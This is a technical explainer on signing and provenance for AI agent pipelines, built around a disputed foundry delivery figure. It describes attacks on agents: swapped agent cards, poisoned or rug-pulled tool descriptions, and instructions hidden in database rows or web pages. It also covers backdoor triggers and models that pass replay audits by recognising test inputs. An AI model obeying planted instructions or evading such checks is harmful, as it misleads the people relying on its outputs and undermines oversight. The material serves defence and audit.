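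If several agents share a key, a signature shows only that one of them signed, and each operator can blame another. The same happens when a person shares credentials with an agent. OpenID Foundation (2026) gives examples from its members. Private equity firms have assistants that log in to email and document systems as a partner, and insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then record the agent's actions as the person's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it.

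More precise identities also make people easier to track. Flanagan worries that services could use agents' identifiers to connect one person's activities in different settings. An identifier that lasts for a single job reduces this risk, provided the company that issued it keeps a private record of what it stood for.

### Enrolment, rotation and revocation

Liu and Yu's protocol needs a closed registry. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an individual draft, not a standard, proposes a more open system in which several registrars compete to enrol agents. Agents with security hardware would get the highest trust tier, and software-only agents could join at a lower one. Security hardware can make a key harder to copy, but the key's owner may still be dishonest. Competition could also favour lenient registrars, and if a verifier accepts several registrars, the least careful one limits its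 safety.

Deployers also need to replace keys. If the reporting firm changes its key every three months, the registry must keep the old public keys, with the dates each was valid, or nobody will be able to verify last year's reports.

A leaked key is harder to deal with. Suppose the firm signed the foundry report on 3 June, a thief copied the key on 10 June, and the firm revoked it on 20 June. When an auditor checks the report in August, a verifier that rejects everything signed with a revoked key will reject the genuine report, while one that accepts records dated before 10 June will also accept a forgery that the thief has backdated to 3 June.

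The auditor therefore needs independent evidence that *R*₃ existed before the leak. This could be an entry in a public log, or a later record that contains the hash of *R*₃ and was signed and dated by someone the thief couldn't impersonate. Without such evidence, if the firm regretted the report, it could also claim that its key had been stolen, revoke it, and disown everything signed with it. Even with a log, the auditor may have to rely on the firm for the date of the leak.

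Short-lived keys limit the damage from a stolen key. If a key is valid for one hour, a thief can forge records only for that hour, as long as the verifier has independent evidence of when each record was made.

### Identities for running programs

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) issues short-lived identities to workloads (running programs). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE and SPIRE, the software that implements it, among the standards that could be used for agents.

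The writer might have the name `spiffe://reporting-firm.example/writer`. It starts without a password or key and requests an identity from a SPIRE process on the same machine. That process checks with the operating system, or with the Kubernetes software that manages the firm's containers, which program is calling and where it came from. If the result matches a rule an administrator wrote, the writer gets a certificate linking the name to a new public key. The certificate often lasts about an hour, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires, so developers don't have to leave a permanent key in a configuration file.

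The 20 copies of the writer would normally share one SPIFFE name but have different keys. The name identifies the service. If somebody keeps the certificate, it can also identify the copy.

SPIFFE was built mainly to let programs recognise each other while connected, so using it for link records takes extra work. The firm would have to store each certificate with the record it supports, along with the issuing authority's public key and evidence of the signing time. The authority usually belongs to the firm, so the manufacturer would also have to accept that authority as a trust anchor.

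### A genuine service with a swapped card

Before sending work to the writer, the manufacturer's agent reads the writer's A2A agent card. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how Rossoctl, a program for managing agents on Kubernetes, checks such a card. Rossoctl either fetches the card over a connection where both ends prove their identity, or verifies the card's JSON Web Signature. Both checks use SPIFFE identities.

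Both can succeed with a false card. A developer writes the card, a build system packages it, and the package goes into a registry or a configuration store in the cluster. An attacker who can write to that store could replace the writer's address in the card with their own server's. The writer would still be a genuine service with a valid identity, but the card it served would direct the manufacturer's findings to the attacker. Signing the card when the service starts wouldn't help, because the service would sign the altered version. The attacker could also insert poisoned tool definitions, which ETDI, an extension of MCP, signs separately.

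Red Hat's remedy is to sign the card when it is built, using Sigstore, a system that avoids long-lived signing keys:

1. The build job obtains a token from GitHub that identifies the job.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that lasts for minutes.
3. The job signs the card, together with a statement of the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build process.
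4. Rekor, a public append-only log, records the signature and certificate.
5. The job discards the private key.

Rossoctl later verifies the signature, compares the signer with the expected repository and build process, and checks that the event is in the log. The changed address would invalidate the signature. SPIFFE still identifies the running service, so the two checks cover different stages.

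Even when an operator turns on enforcement, the current version of Rossoctl accepts cards that have no Sigstore signature, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. The attacker could therefore remove the signature along with the old address. An operator could prevent this by listing the services that already sign their cards and rejecting unsigned cards from those services. The attacker might also restore an old card with a genuine signature, unless the operator checks that the card is the latest version. An attacker who takes over the build process can have a false card signed in the normal way. Red Hat acknowledges that neither layer proves that an agent has the skills listed on its card.

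### The same key, a different model

The reporting firm may tell its customers that the writer uses a particular language model, then switch to a cheaper one. The model's provider could also change the model without telling the firm. Either way, the runtime would keep signing with the same key, and every link record would verify, because the signature covers the text and not the computation that produced it.

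Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes two defences, a certificate that lists what an agent is made of and a test that runs the declared model again. Besides the usual names, public key and dates, the certificate contains:

- the model's provider, name and version
- a list of tools, each with its version, permissions and a hash
- limits on delegation, permitted models and the rate of requests
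- a statement of how closely the agent can reproduce its own outputs

The certificate contains a SHA-256 hash of the agent's tool list in canonical form. Whenever the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the agent's current tool list and refuses access if the two hashes differ. If the writer gets a web browser after certification, it needs a new certificate. Conversations and user instructions can change freely because the certificate doesn't cover them. It doesn't cover the agent's standing prompt either, so the firm could completely rewrite the writer's instructions without invalidating the certificate.

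The check is only as reliable as the list the verifier receives. A runtime could falsely submit the certified list while the agent uses a tool that isn't on it. A proxy can block calls to unlisted tools, but only if the agent has no other way to reach them. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers its public description and not its code, so the supplier can change how the tool works without changing the hash. The model field has the same weakness, because it records a name and version that the runtime reports.

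### Running the declared model again

The second defence tests whether the model named in the certificate could have produced the output. The verifier runs that model on the recorded input with the same settings and compares the new output with the signed one. The sender's signature covers a hash of the input, so a dishonest agent can't later substitute an input that would explain its output.

At the strictest level, the two texts must be identical. Otherwise Zhou uses a score called CharMatch:

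CharMatch = number of positions with the same character / length of the longer text

An output passes if its score is at least θ. The score works poorly for the foundry report. If the second run adds one word at the beginning, every later character shifts, and two reports with the same meaning may get a very low score. But if somebody changes 79 to 97 in a report of 3,000 characters, only two characters differ and the score is 0.9993. The altered report would pass even the strict threshold of 0.98 that Zhou uses for computer code.

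A signed output that passes one check tells us little about the others, so Zhou also calculates what a series of checks can establish. Let *p* be the proportion of inputs on which the model actually in use would fail the comparison. If the checks are independent, the probability that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small number α and solving for *p* gives the upper bound

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

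With α = 0.05 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or 2.95 per cent. After 100 passes and no failures, the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on at most about 3 per cent of inputs. If the true rate were 3 per cent, 100 straight passes would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound rises to 4.5 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 passes without a failure.

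The bound applies only to inputs like the ones tested, and it is not the probability that someone has swapped the model. Suppose the firm's substitute misbehaves only when a customer asks about this foundry, which happens in one job in a thousand. It would pass 100 random checks about 90 per cent of the time. The firm could pass more often if it recognised the test inputs and sent only those to the declared model. The verifier should therefore choose jobs at random after the firm has signed their outputs.

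### When honest outputs vary

The bound assumes that the declared model would pass the checks itself. Zhou tested this on nine models from seven providers, with the temperature set to zero to reduce random variation, and made 15,120 comparisons. The average scores for two runs of the same model included:

| Model | Average CharMatch between its own runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
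| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Two honest runs of Kimi K2.5 were barely more alike than outputs from two different models, which scored 0.114 on average. That average is above the threshold of 0.10 that Zhou suggests for prose, though Zhou describes it as well below, so a substitute model with an average score would pass.

The best single threshold across all nine models was 0.146, with a Youden's J of 0.572. Youden's J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so the share of honest runs that fail and the share of substitutes that pass add up to about 43 per cent. Zhou estimates that at most 2 per cent of substitutes pass at a similar threshold. If that is right, about 41 per cent of honest runs fail. An honest model with that failure rate would pass ten checks in a row about once in 200 attempts, so a verifier would almost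 never get the 100 passes that the 3 per cent bound requires.

The verifier could allow some failures and compare the failure rate with the model's usual rate. A complete swap would still stand out, because 98 outputs in 100 would fail instead of the usual 41. But random variation could move the usual figure by ten either way, which would hide a substitute used for only a few jobs. Zhou suggests combining four measures of similarity and flagging an output if any of them falls below its threshold. This should catch more substitutes, but it can only increase the number of honest outputs flagged.

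In another experiment, Zhou trained hidden triggers into three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ten checks caught the altered models about 99 per cent of the time. These were easy cases because the altered models scored only 0.057 against the originals. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could make the difference smaller.

The test works best for very stable models or for tasks whose output has a fixed form. It takes at least as much computation as the original job and requires the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time an auditor arrives a year later.

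### Verifiability along a chain

Replaying one agent doesn't verify the input it received from another. In the foundry job, a verifier might confirm that the writer's declared model produces the signed report from the recorded findings. But if nobody can replay the research agent, those findings could have come from any model.

Zhou states this as a theorem about agents *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, numbered in order after the person who ordered the work. If *v*ₖ is the first agent whose outputs nobody can replay, no verifier can trace the output of any later agent back through a fully checked computation, even if every later agent passes its own replay. In the foundry job, the planner is *v*₁, the research agent is *v*₂ and the writer is *v*₃. If nobody can replay the research agent's outputs, *k* = 2 and no verifier can trace the writer's report back in this way.

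The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it helps in planning a pipeline. Zhou recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle and less repeatable ones at the end, where no other agent depends on them. If that isn't possible, a person can review the doubtful output before it goes further, or a second system can repeat the work. A missing record has the same effect as an agent that nobody can replay, because the verifier has no signed input for the next step.

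Statistical checks also get weaker over several steps. Suppose the planner, research agent and writer have each passed 100 checks. For each one, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Up to about 9 per cent of jobs could then contain a failure somewhere, and our confidence that all three bounds hold could be as low as 85 per cent.

### Hardware attestation

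A trusted execution environment can avoid the problem of varying outputs. It is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. It hashes the program when the program loads and signs the hash with a key that the hardware protects. If the hash covers the model's files, the manufacturer can use it to check that the firm ran the declared model, and doesn't need to reproduce the model's text.

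This is stronger evidence than a replay, but it depends on the hardware maker and on the measurement covering everything that matters, and a tool added later may fall outside it. Zhou notes that most hosted model services don't offer customers such hardware. BAID, another system, proves the model's entire computation cryptographically, but creating a proof takes about 120 seconds. Zhou's own cryptographic proof is much faster because it covers only the comparison between two texts. It hides the texts from the verifier but can't show that the second one came from the declared model, so the verifier has to trust whoever ran the replay.

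### What NIST published in 2026

In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They asked what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. They also asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to make logs of agents' actions tamper-proof. The NCCoE received around 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Most respondents who addressed standards preferred to develop existing ones rather than start again.

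The project was to start with agents inside organisations, where administrators have more control. The paper excluded external agents from untrusted sources, and the NCCoE has since added consumer uses. A hand-off between two companies, like the one in the foundry job, is harder than the cases the paper started with because neither company manages the other's keys.

In September, NIST (2026) announced the final version of its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. The guidelines cover signing keys, token lifetimes, revocation and logging. Help Net Security reports that cloud providers and their customers are supposed to coordinate their response when a key is compromised. Much of the advice on keys would also apply to link records.

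On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. The signing key belongs in the runtime for the same reasons.

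NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the concept paper used "AI". Biometric Update attributes the change to an executive order from September. NIST accepts that existing standards and technology don't yet meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations, followed by a practical guide for organisations.

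## One scheme for agents, tools and resources

In the foundry job, the vendor's database and the foundry's own web page still have no link records, and the 97 may have come from either. The same kind of record can serve both with small changes, because a signature can cover any bytes, whether a language model, a database or a web server produced them.

Liu and Yu's runtime signs only what an agent releases, not the tool responses the agent has read. An auditor could therefore establish that the manufacturer's research agent released the 97, but not whether the database had supplied it.

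### What differs between the kinds of component

| Component | Bytes the signature covers | Who can sign | When | What a valid signature supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | the text it released | its deployer's runtime | at each release | this deployer released this text after these earlier records |
| Tool: code | the package or program file | the developer or build system | at each build | this developer published this code |
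| Tool: description | the name, explanation and input format | the tool's provider | at each new version | this provider published this description |
| Tool: result | the reply to one call | the server that ran the tool | at each call | this server gave this reply to this request |
| Resource, signed by its publisher | the document | the author or publisher | at publication | this publisher released this document |
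| Resource, unsigned | the bytes received, with their address and time | the gateway that fetched them | at each fetch | this gateway vouches for having received these bytes from this address |

A publisher usually signs a document before the job that uses it exists. A foundry that signed a data sheet in January couldn't have included the nonce or parent hash of a job in June. The manufacturer's software therefore has to create the link record when it reads the data sheet, with an output hash that covers the whole file, including the foundry's signature. The signature identifies the publisher, and the link record shows where the document was used in the job.

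A tool result doesn't need this extra step, because the server produces the result in answer to a particular call and can include that call's hash in the record it signs.

### The foundry job with all its records

The job needs three more link records: *Q* for the research agent's query, *D* for the database result and *W* for the web page. The findings, *R*₂, then have several parents.

| Field | *Q* (query) | *D* (database result) | *W* (web page) | *R*₂ (findings) |
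|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | manufacturer, researcher | data vendor, database tool | manufacturer, web gateway | manufacturer, researcher |
| Kind | agent | tool | resource | agent |
| Output hash covers | the query | the rows returned | the page as received | the findings |
| Parents | *R*₁ | *Q* | *R*₁ | *R*₁, *D*, *W* |
| Extra fields | hash of the tool's description | date of the data | address, time of fetch | none |
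| Signed with the key of | manufacturer | data vendor | manufacturer | manufacturer |

The final report, *R*₃, now completes a set of six records, but the longest path to it (*R*₁, *Q*, *D*, *R*₂, *R*₃) has only five, so Liu and Yu's depth check would reject this genuine history.

If the rows in *D* give 97, the vendor released the wrong figure, and the manufacturer has the vendor's signature to prove it. If *D* gives 79 but the findings give 97, the error came from the research agent or something else it read. In that case, if the page in *W* gives 97, the agent probably took the number from there, but the records can't confirm it because both sources were in the model's context when it wrote.

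Including *Q* protects both sides. Without it, a signed reply of 97 could be the correct answer about another foundry or about the year before. Because *D* contains the hash of *Q*, the manufacturer can't attach the reply to a different question, and the vendor can prove what the agent asked.

Some vendors will refuse to sign, if only because a signature makes it easier to hold them responsible for their mistakes. The manufacturer's runtime can then sign a record of what it received from them. This record helps the manufacturer's engineers find a fault, but it is weak evidence against the vendor, because the manufacturer could have made up the entries. A separate signature also adds little for a tool that runs inside the manufacturer's own program, such as a calculator, because one company controls both keys.

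Runtimes often shorten a long reply before passing it to the model. If the vendor returned 2,000 rows and the model received only ten, the runtime should record hashes of both the full reply and the shortened text. Otherwise an auditor could find the correct figure in *D* and wrongly conclude that the model had received it.

### A tool's code, description and results

A server runs a tool's code to produce a result for each call. The model sees neither the code nor the server. It chooses the tool and fills in the arguments using a description that gives the tool's name, explains in plain language what it does, and lists the inputs it accepts.

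Signed code is useful to whoever installs the tool. The manufacturer can hash a package it downloads and compare the result with the developer's signed hash. It can't check the vendor's database tool this way, because the tool runs on the vendor's machines and the vendor could publish one version of the code and run another.

A tool's description is an input to the model, so changing its wording can change the agent's behaviour even if the code stays the same. Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer reads and approves this description in March: "Returns the on-time delivery rate for a supplier." In June the server supplies a longer one, which adds that the rate is provisional and that the agent should prefer any figure on the supplier's own website. The agent's software fetches the new text with the list of tools and passes it to the model. Unless the software compares the two versions, nobody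 asks the engineer to approve the change. Security researchers call changing a tool's description after approval in this way a rug pull.

The vendor's signature alone won't stop it, because the vendor can sign the June description as easily as the March one. The manufacturer needs to store the hash of the version its engineer approved and compare it with the hash of what the server supplies. If they differ, the software should withhold the tool until somebody has read the new text. The signature still shows whether the vendor or an intruder wrote the change. ETDI, the extension of MCP that signs tool definitions, combines signatures with version numbers and a fresh approval for each change. The tool-list hash in Zhou's capability certificates would also expose the edit.

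None of this covers what the tool returns. The vendor signed the description in March, before the June result existed. Somebody might since have typed a false delivery rate into the database, or hidden an instruction to the model in a comments field. The tool would return the poisoned row even though its code and description were unchanged. A signature on the result would establish that the row came from the vendor, though not that it was true, and would be better evidence than the agent's own account of what the tool returned.

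### Signing a tool call before it runs

Deployers have to add most of these signatures themselves, since A2A's standard signature covers only the agent card. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) says that MCP's basic design doesn't require anyone to authenticate a tool request, check that it is recent, or make it auditable before the tool runs. Both protocols have metadata fields that could carry a link record, but two companies would have to agree on its format.

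Jamshidi and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in January 2026, propose that a company sign every tool call before it lets the call go ahead. They put the call in a manifest with three parts:

*M* = (*M*ᵤ, *M*ₘ, τ)

*M*ᵤ holds what the user may see, such as a request number, the task and whether to display the output. *M*ₘ holds the model's name, the tool's identifier, the arguments, the scope of access and the policy that applies. τ is a timestamp with a period of validity. In the paper's example, the manifest is for a model's call to a financial risk tool, with permission to read and analyse, and has a validity setting of 300, presumably seconds.

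A call then goes through these steps:

1. The language model drafts a request. Ordinary software turns it into a manifest, puts the manifest in canonical form and computes its hash.
2. A policy checker applies a list of yes-or-no rules. The required fields must be present, the policy must allow the tool and the scope, the timestamp must be recent, and the visible part must agree with the rest.
3. If the manifest passes every rule, a hardware security module signs the hash. This device makes signatures without releasing its key. If any rule fails, the module signs nothing and the call stops.
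4. A verifier checks the signature.
5. The system appends the manifest, the signature and the time to a Merkle log.
6. The tool runs. The system hashes the output and exports it to an auditor as a tuple of the log's current root, the output hash, and the times that execution and verification took.

In the foundry job, this would stop the research agent from calling a tool that the manufacturer's policy doesn't allow. It helps much less with the 97, because the vendor signs nothing and the company signs the manifest before the output exists. In step 6 the system hashes the exported tuple but doesn't sign it, so anyone who controls the export can replace the output and recompute every hash before the auditor receives them. The manifest also refers to the tool by its identifier, so a new description under the old identifier would pass unless the policy had a rule about it. A designer could easily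 add the description's hash to *M*ₘ.

Parts of the mathematics are doubtful too. Jamshidi and colleagues bound the probability of a successful replay by ε/*T*, where ε is the timing uncertainty and *T* is the length of the validity period. By this formula, a longer period makes replay less likely, but in practice it gives a thief more time to use a copied manifest. They also give two formulas for the log's root. One is an ordinary Merkle root, but the other, *R*ₜ₊₁ = H(*R*ₜ ‖ H(*M*ₜ₊₁)), is a plain hash chain, which doesn't allow the short proofs they claim for the log.

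### How strong the measurements are

Jamshidi and colleagues tested batches of 100 to 50,000 manifests with GPT-5.3, LLaMA-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They inserted expired, malformed, replayed and unauthorised manifests, then switched off parts of the system to find out what each part contributed:

| Configuration | Invalid manifests accepted | Replays detected | Audit completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
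| Without signing | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Without the check on timestamps | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| Without the log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| Without canonical encoding | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

As one would expect, the largest losses are in replay detection, which collapses without the timestamp check, and in the audit trail, which degrades most without the log.

The absolute figures are harder to believe. Checks on signatures, dates and permitted tools follow fixed rules, so they should let no invalid manifest through. Liu and Yu's verifier accepted none of 27,000. An acceptance rate of 0.8 per cent suggests a mistake in the program or in the labelling of the test cases, and it contradicts the negligible rate that Jamshidi and colleagues derive in their own analysis.

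About one verification in five failed, whatever the batch size. The paper attributes much of this to delays in propagating key revocations. In the largest batch, the weaker of the two signing keys accounted for more than 7,400 such errors. By then the other key was used for over 80 per cent of signatures, so if each error was a separate manifest, the verifier rejected about three quarters of everything signed with the weaker key. No company could run a service this way, but the problem is realistic for anyone who has to revoke keys across many machines.

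The main scaling result, an R² of 0.998, is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from plotting manifests processed against manifests submitted. Any system that eventually processes everything it receives will produce a nearly straight line, however slow it is. Verification times also differed significantly between the three language models, which is odd because checking a signature doesn't involve the model.

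The published settings are too incomplete for anyone to repeat the experiment. The table that should list them still contains the instruction "specify actual value" for several entries, and it does not specify which signature scheme the team used or how many runs it did. The workloads were synthetic. In a further test with healthcare, financial, document-retrieval and multi-agent scenarios, the system reportedly rejected 98.7 to 99.4 per cent of the inserted attacks and took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds per verification, but the team built that environment itself. The paper is worth reading for the idea of a signed permission slip for each call, but its results are weak evidence that the system works.

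### Documents that carry their own signatures

The foundry could publish its delivery figures as a signed PDF. Unlike TLS protection, the signature stays with the file, so the research agent can check it even if the file came from a cache or a business partner. But the agent's software will usually extract the text before the model reads it, and the signature doesn't cover the extracted text. If a faulty converter turned 79 into 97, the signature on the PDF would still verify. The record *W* should therefore contain hashes of both the file and the extracted text.

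The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to images, video, PDFs and other files. Its basic unit is also called a manifest, but is unrelated to the tool-call manifest above. A C2PA manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which program made it and what edits followed. One assertion holds a hash of the file's content. A claim lists the hashes of all the assertions, and the signer signs the claim.

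To check a file, a verifier validates the signer's certificate and the signature on the claim. It then hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash in the claim. Finally, it hashes the content, excluding the manifest's bytes, and compares the result with the hash in the assertion that covers the content. The certificate typically belongs to the company or program that produced the file, so it needn't identify a human author.

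C2PA also records where a derived work came from. If the reporting firm includes the foundry's signed delivery chart in its final report, the report's manifest lists the chart as an ingredient and states how the two are related. An ingredient is a parent if the new file is an edited version of it, a component if the new file contains it, or an input if a program such as a language model used it to produce something else. The firm's software copies the chart's manifest into the report's file and puts a hash of that manifest in the ingredient entry. A reader can then trace the report back to the foundry without contacting the foundry. The structure is the same as a link record with a list of parent hashes.

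A reader who has the report without the original chart file can check the foundry's signature on the chart's manifest, but can't hash the chart themselves. They have to rely on the result that the firm's software recorded when it added the chart as an ingredient. The firm could also leave an ingredient off the list, just as an agent can omit a parent from a link record.

Anyone can strip the manifest from a file, and the file then looks as though nobody ever signed it. If the manufacturer's software hashed the complete file on arrival and saved the hash in a link record, an auditor who later receives a stripped copy will see that its hash doesn't match.

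### Pages nobody signed

Most web pages have no signature from their author, and the foundry's customer page is probably one of them. The manufacturer can send the agent's web requests through a gateway, a server that fetches each page and signs a record of what it received. For the foundry's page, the record should contain:

- the address requested, and the final address if the website redirected the request
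- the time of the fetch, and whether the gateway used a stored copy
- the website's status code, which distinguishes a real page from an error message
- the hash of the bytes received
- the hash of the text that the gateway passed to the agent

The gateway's signature supports the statement "the gateway received these bytes from this address at 10:01". It isn't the foundry's signature, so the foundry can still deny having published the page. The gateway's TLS connection gave it good reason to believe it had reached the foundry's website, but, as explained earlier, the connection leaves no proof of this for an auditor, who has to trust the gateway.

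How far to trust a gateway's record depends on who runs the gateway. If the manufacturer is in a dispute with the foundry over a figure on the page, a record from the manufacturer's own gateway is a statement by an interested party. A record from an independent gateway would be more convincing, and records from two independent gateways that fetched the same bytes from different networks would be stronger evidence still. TLSNotary, a protocol for proving what a website sent, splits the connection's secret keys between the client and a notary so that the client can't invent the reply alone. The auditor must still trust the notary not to collude with the client. If the foundry is willing to cooperate, it could sign its replies under the HTTP Message Signatures standard, and the gateway could keep that signature with its record.

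Two fetches of the same address can return different bytes, even when both are recorded accurately. The foundry may show one page to logged-in customers and another to everyone else, or it may recognise an AI agent and give it a page with more flattering figures. A gateway that looks like an ordinary browser might never receive that page. Many sites also build their pages with scripts, so the bytes sent over the network can differ from what a visitor sees.

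The gateway should store the bytes as well as their hash. If the page contained hidden instructions for the agent to report 97, an auditor can find them in the stored copy even after the foundry has removed them from the page. With the hash alone, the auditor could only check a copy that somebody else had kept.

### What the model vendors sign

The companies that supply language models could sign some of this evidence themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, compares four of these companies. All four offer tools that retrieve documents and cite their sources, but none gives cryptographic proof of where a document came from. The model writes the citations, so a citation can be wrong in the same way as the sentence it supports.

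The vendors differ more in what they protect when a model calls a tool:

| Vendor | Protection at the level of a call | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | encrypted reasoning, tied to the earlier conversation for some models and accounts | Anthropic's servers |
| Google | encrypted reasoning attached to tool calls | Google's servers |
| OpenAI | rules on the format of the arguments, but no signature | no signature to check |
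| AWS | a log entry, but no signature of its own | no signature to check |

Anthropic's Claude models produce reasoning before they answer, and the company's programming interface (API) returns it in a "thinking block" with a field called `signature`. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation describes the field as a cryptographic token that the API uses to verify that Claude generated the block. AWS's *Thinking encryption* gives the same purpose for Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, so AWS customers can receive Anthropic's signatures even though AWS adds none of its own.

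According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, the field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer returns the block with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts the copy so that the model can continue from where it stopped. No display setting returns the raw reasoning, according to the documentation, although Ansari describes one as doing so. The readable text is a summary by a different model, and many models leave it out by default. If a developer types text into the empty summary of such a block, the server ignores it. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that Claude's signature covers the readable text in a saved transcript.

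A newer feature comes closer to a signature chain. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether a thinking block has come back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Suppose the research agent reads 79 in the database result and then produces a thinking block. If somebody changes the 79 to 97 in the saved conversation and sends it back, the API should return an error. Changing a tool description should cause the same error. The check covers only what came before a thinking block, so it doesn't protect the findings that the agent writes after its last one.

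The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. A developer who needs to edit earlier messages can have the affected blocks removed, and the API's response then lists them.

Anthropic introduced this to hinder distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the messages before a thinking block. The feature wasn't meant to help outsiders audit an agent, and they can do little with it because only Anthropic's servers can read the block. On four of the models (Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), the servers will read it only for the account that created it or one linked to it. If an auditor submitted the manufacturer's transcript from an unlinked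 account, the API would drop the thinking and continue without an error. The auditor would need the manufacturer to run the test, and would have to trust Anthropic to report the result accurately. In this respect the field is closer to a message authentication code than to a public signature.

Google's Gemini models return something similar. The API attaches signatures to tool calls, and Google's *Thought signatures* describes these as encrypted representations of the model's reasoning. When Gemini 3 makes several calls one after another, each has a signature, and the developer must return all of them for the current turn or the request fails. If the model makes several calls at once, only the first has one. The API doesn't require developers to return signatures from earlier turns or those on ordinary text.

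A developer can also skip the check by using either of two dummy values that Google publishes for conversations that began with another company's model or for calls that the developer's own software made. Google's *Thought signatures*, in its edition for the Vertex AI cloud service, permits one of these values as a last resort. A request with an invented tool call can therefore succeed, so an accepted conversation does not prove that Gemini made every call in it.

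Ansari describes both companies' features as evidence of continuity that the provider can check, not evidence of origin that a third party could verify. He still rates call-level signing as deployable now, on a scale based on whether some major vendor has the underlying technology in production. A second rater put it one step lower. Ansari says that someone would have to write a further specification before outsiders could check the signatures.

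An auditor of the foundry report would learn more if each output came with a certificate tying it to the input, the model's weights and the protected hardware that ran the model. Ansari found no vendor that issues such certificates, and puts them in a category he expects to need roughly five to ten years of research.

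## From a verified signer to a level of trust

Suppose the data vendor does sign its replies, and the auditor holds the record *D* with a valid signature and a delivery rate in it. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to choose a foundry on the strength of that rate. Trust attribution means giving content a level of trust because of the component that produced it. For the vendor's reply, the reasoning goes like this:

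1. The signature on *D* is valid, so somebody with a particular private key signed this record.
2. The matching public key is in the manufacturer's registry, and nobody has revoked it.
3. The registry lists the key under the vendor's database tool, so that tool's server released these rows.
4. Under the manufacturer's policy, this vendor is a reliable source of delivery rates.
5. The figure therefore gets a high level of trust, such as "use without a second source".

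A cryptographic check shows whether the signature is valid. Attributing the signature to the vendor also depends on the registry being accurate and the vendor keeping control of its key. The policy on how far to trust the vendor is a judgement about its methods, motives and past accuracy, which no signature can supply. Software can apply the policy, but this doesn't improve the judgement behind it.

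The policy has to cover the kind of statement as well as the component. The manufacturer's might look like this:

| Component | Statement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| data vendor | last year's delivery rate | high |
| data vendor | forecast of next year's rate | low |
| foundry's web page | address and product range | high |
| foundry's web page | its own delivery rate | low |
| any tool or resource | an instruction to the agent | none |

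The foundry is the best source for its own address but a poor source for claims that flatter it. If it reported a delivery rate of 79 per cent on its page, that would be more believable than a claim of 97 per cent. Software can easily apply such a table to a database field called "delivery rate". For a paragraph of prose, a person or a model first has to decide what kind of statement it contains, and can get that wrong.

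### What happened when email tried this

Email has had a signature chain of this type for years. To check a message's origin, receivers mainly use SPF, which checks whether the sending server is on the domain's list of permitted servers, and DKIM, which checks a signature on the message. Under a policy system called DMARC, a domain's owner can ask receivers to reject mail that neither check ties to the domain.

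Mailing lists can break both checks. If the foundry writes to a trade association's mailing list, the list's software may add a footer, which invalidates the signature, and then send the message from its own server, which isn't among the servers the foundry has listed.

*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019) proposes that each relay record the results of its checks when a message arrives, sign the message as it sends it on, and seal its own entry together with those of earlier relays. A receiver checks all the seals and the newest message signature. The chain still counts as valid if older message signatures fail, since later relays may have changed the text.

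A valid chain is evidence that the association's server sent this text and recorded a pass when the message arrived. But the receiver can't repeat the check on the original message, so Andersen and colleagues compare the relay's entry to testimony. A spammer who runs a relay can invent a message from the foundry, record that it passed and seal it, and the chain will verify. They therefore tell receivers to treat every relay with suspicion, and leave it to each receiver's policy whether to accept a relay's record.

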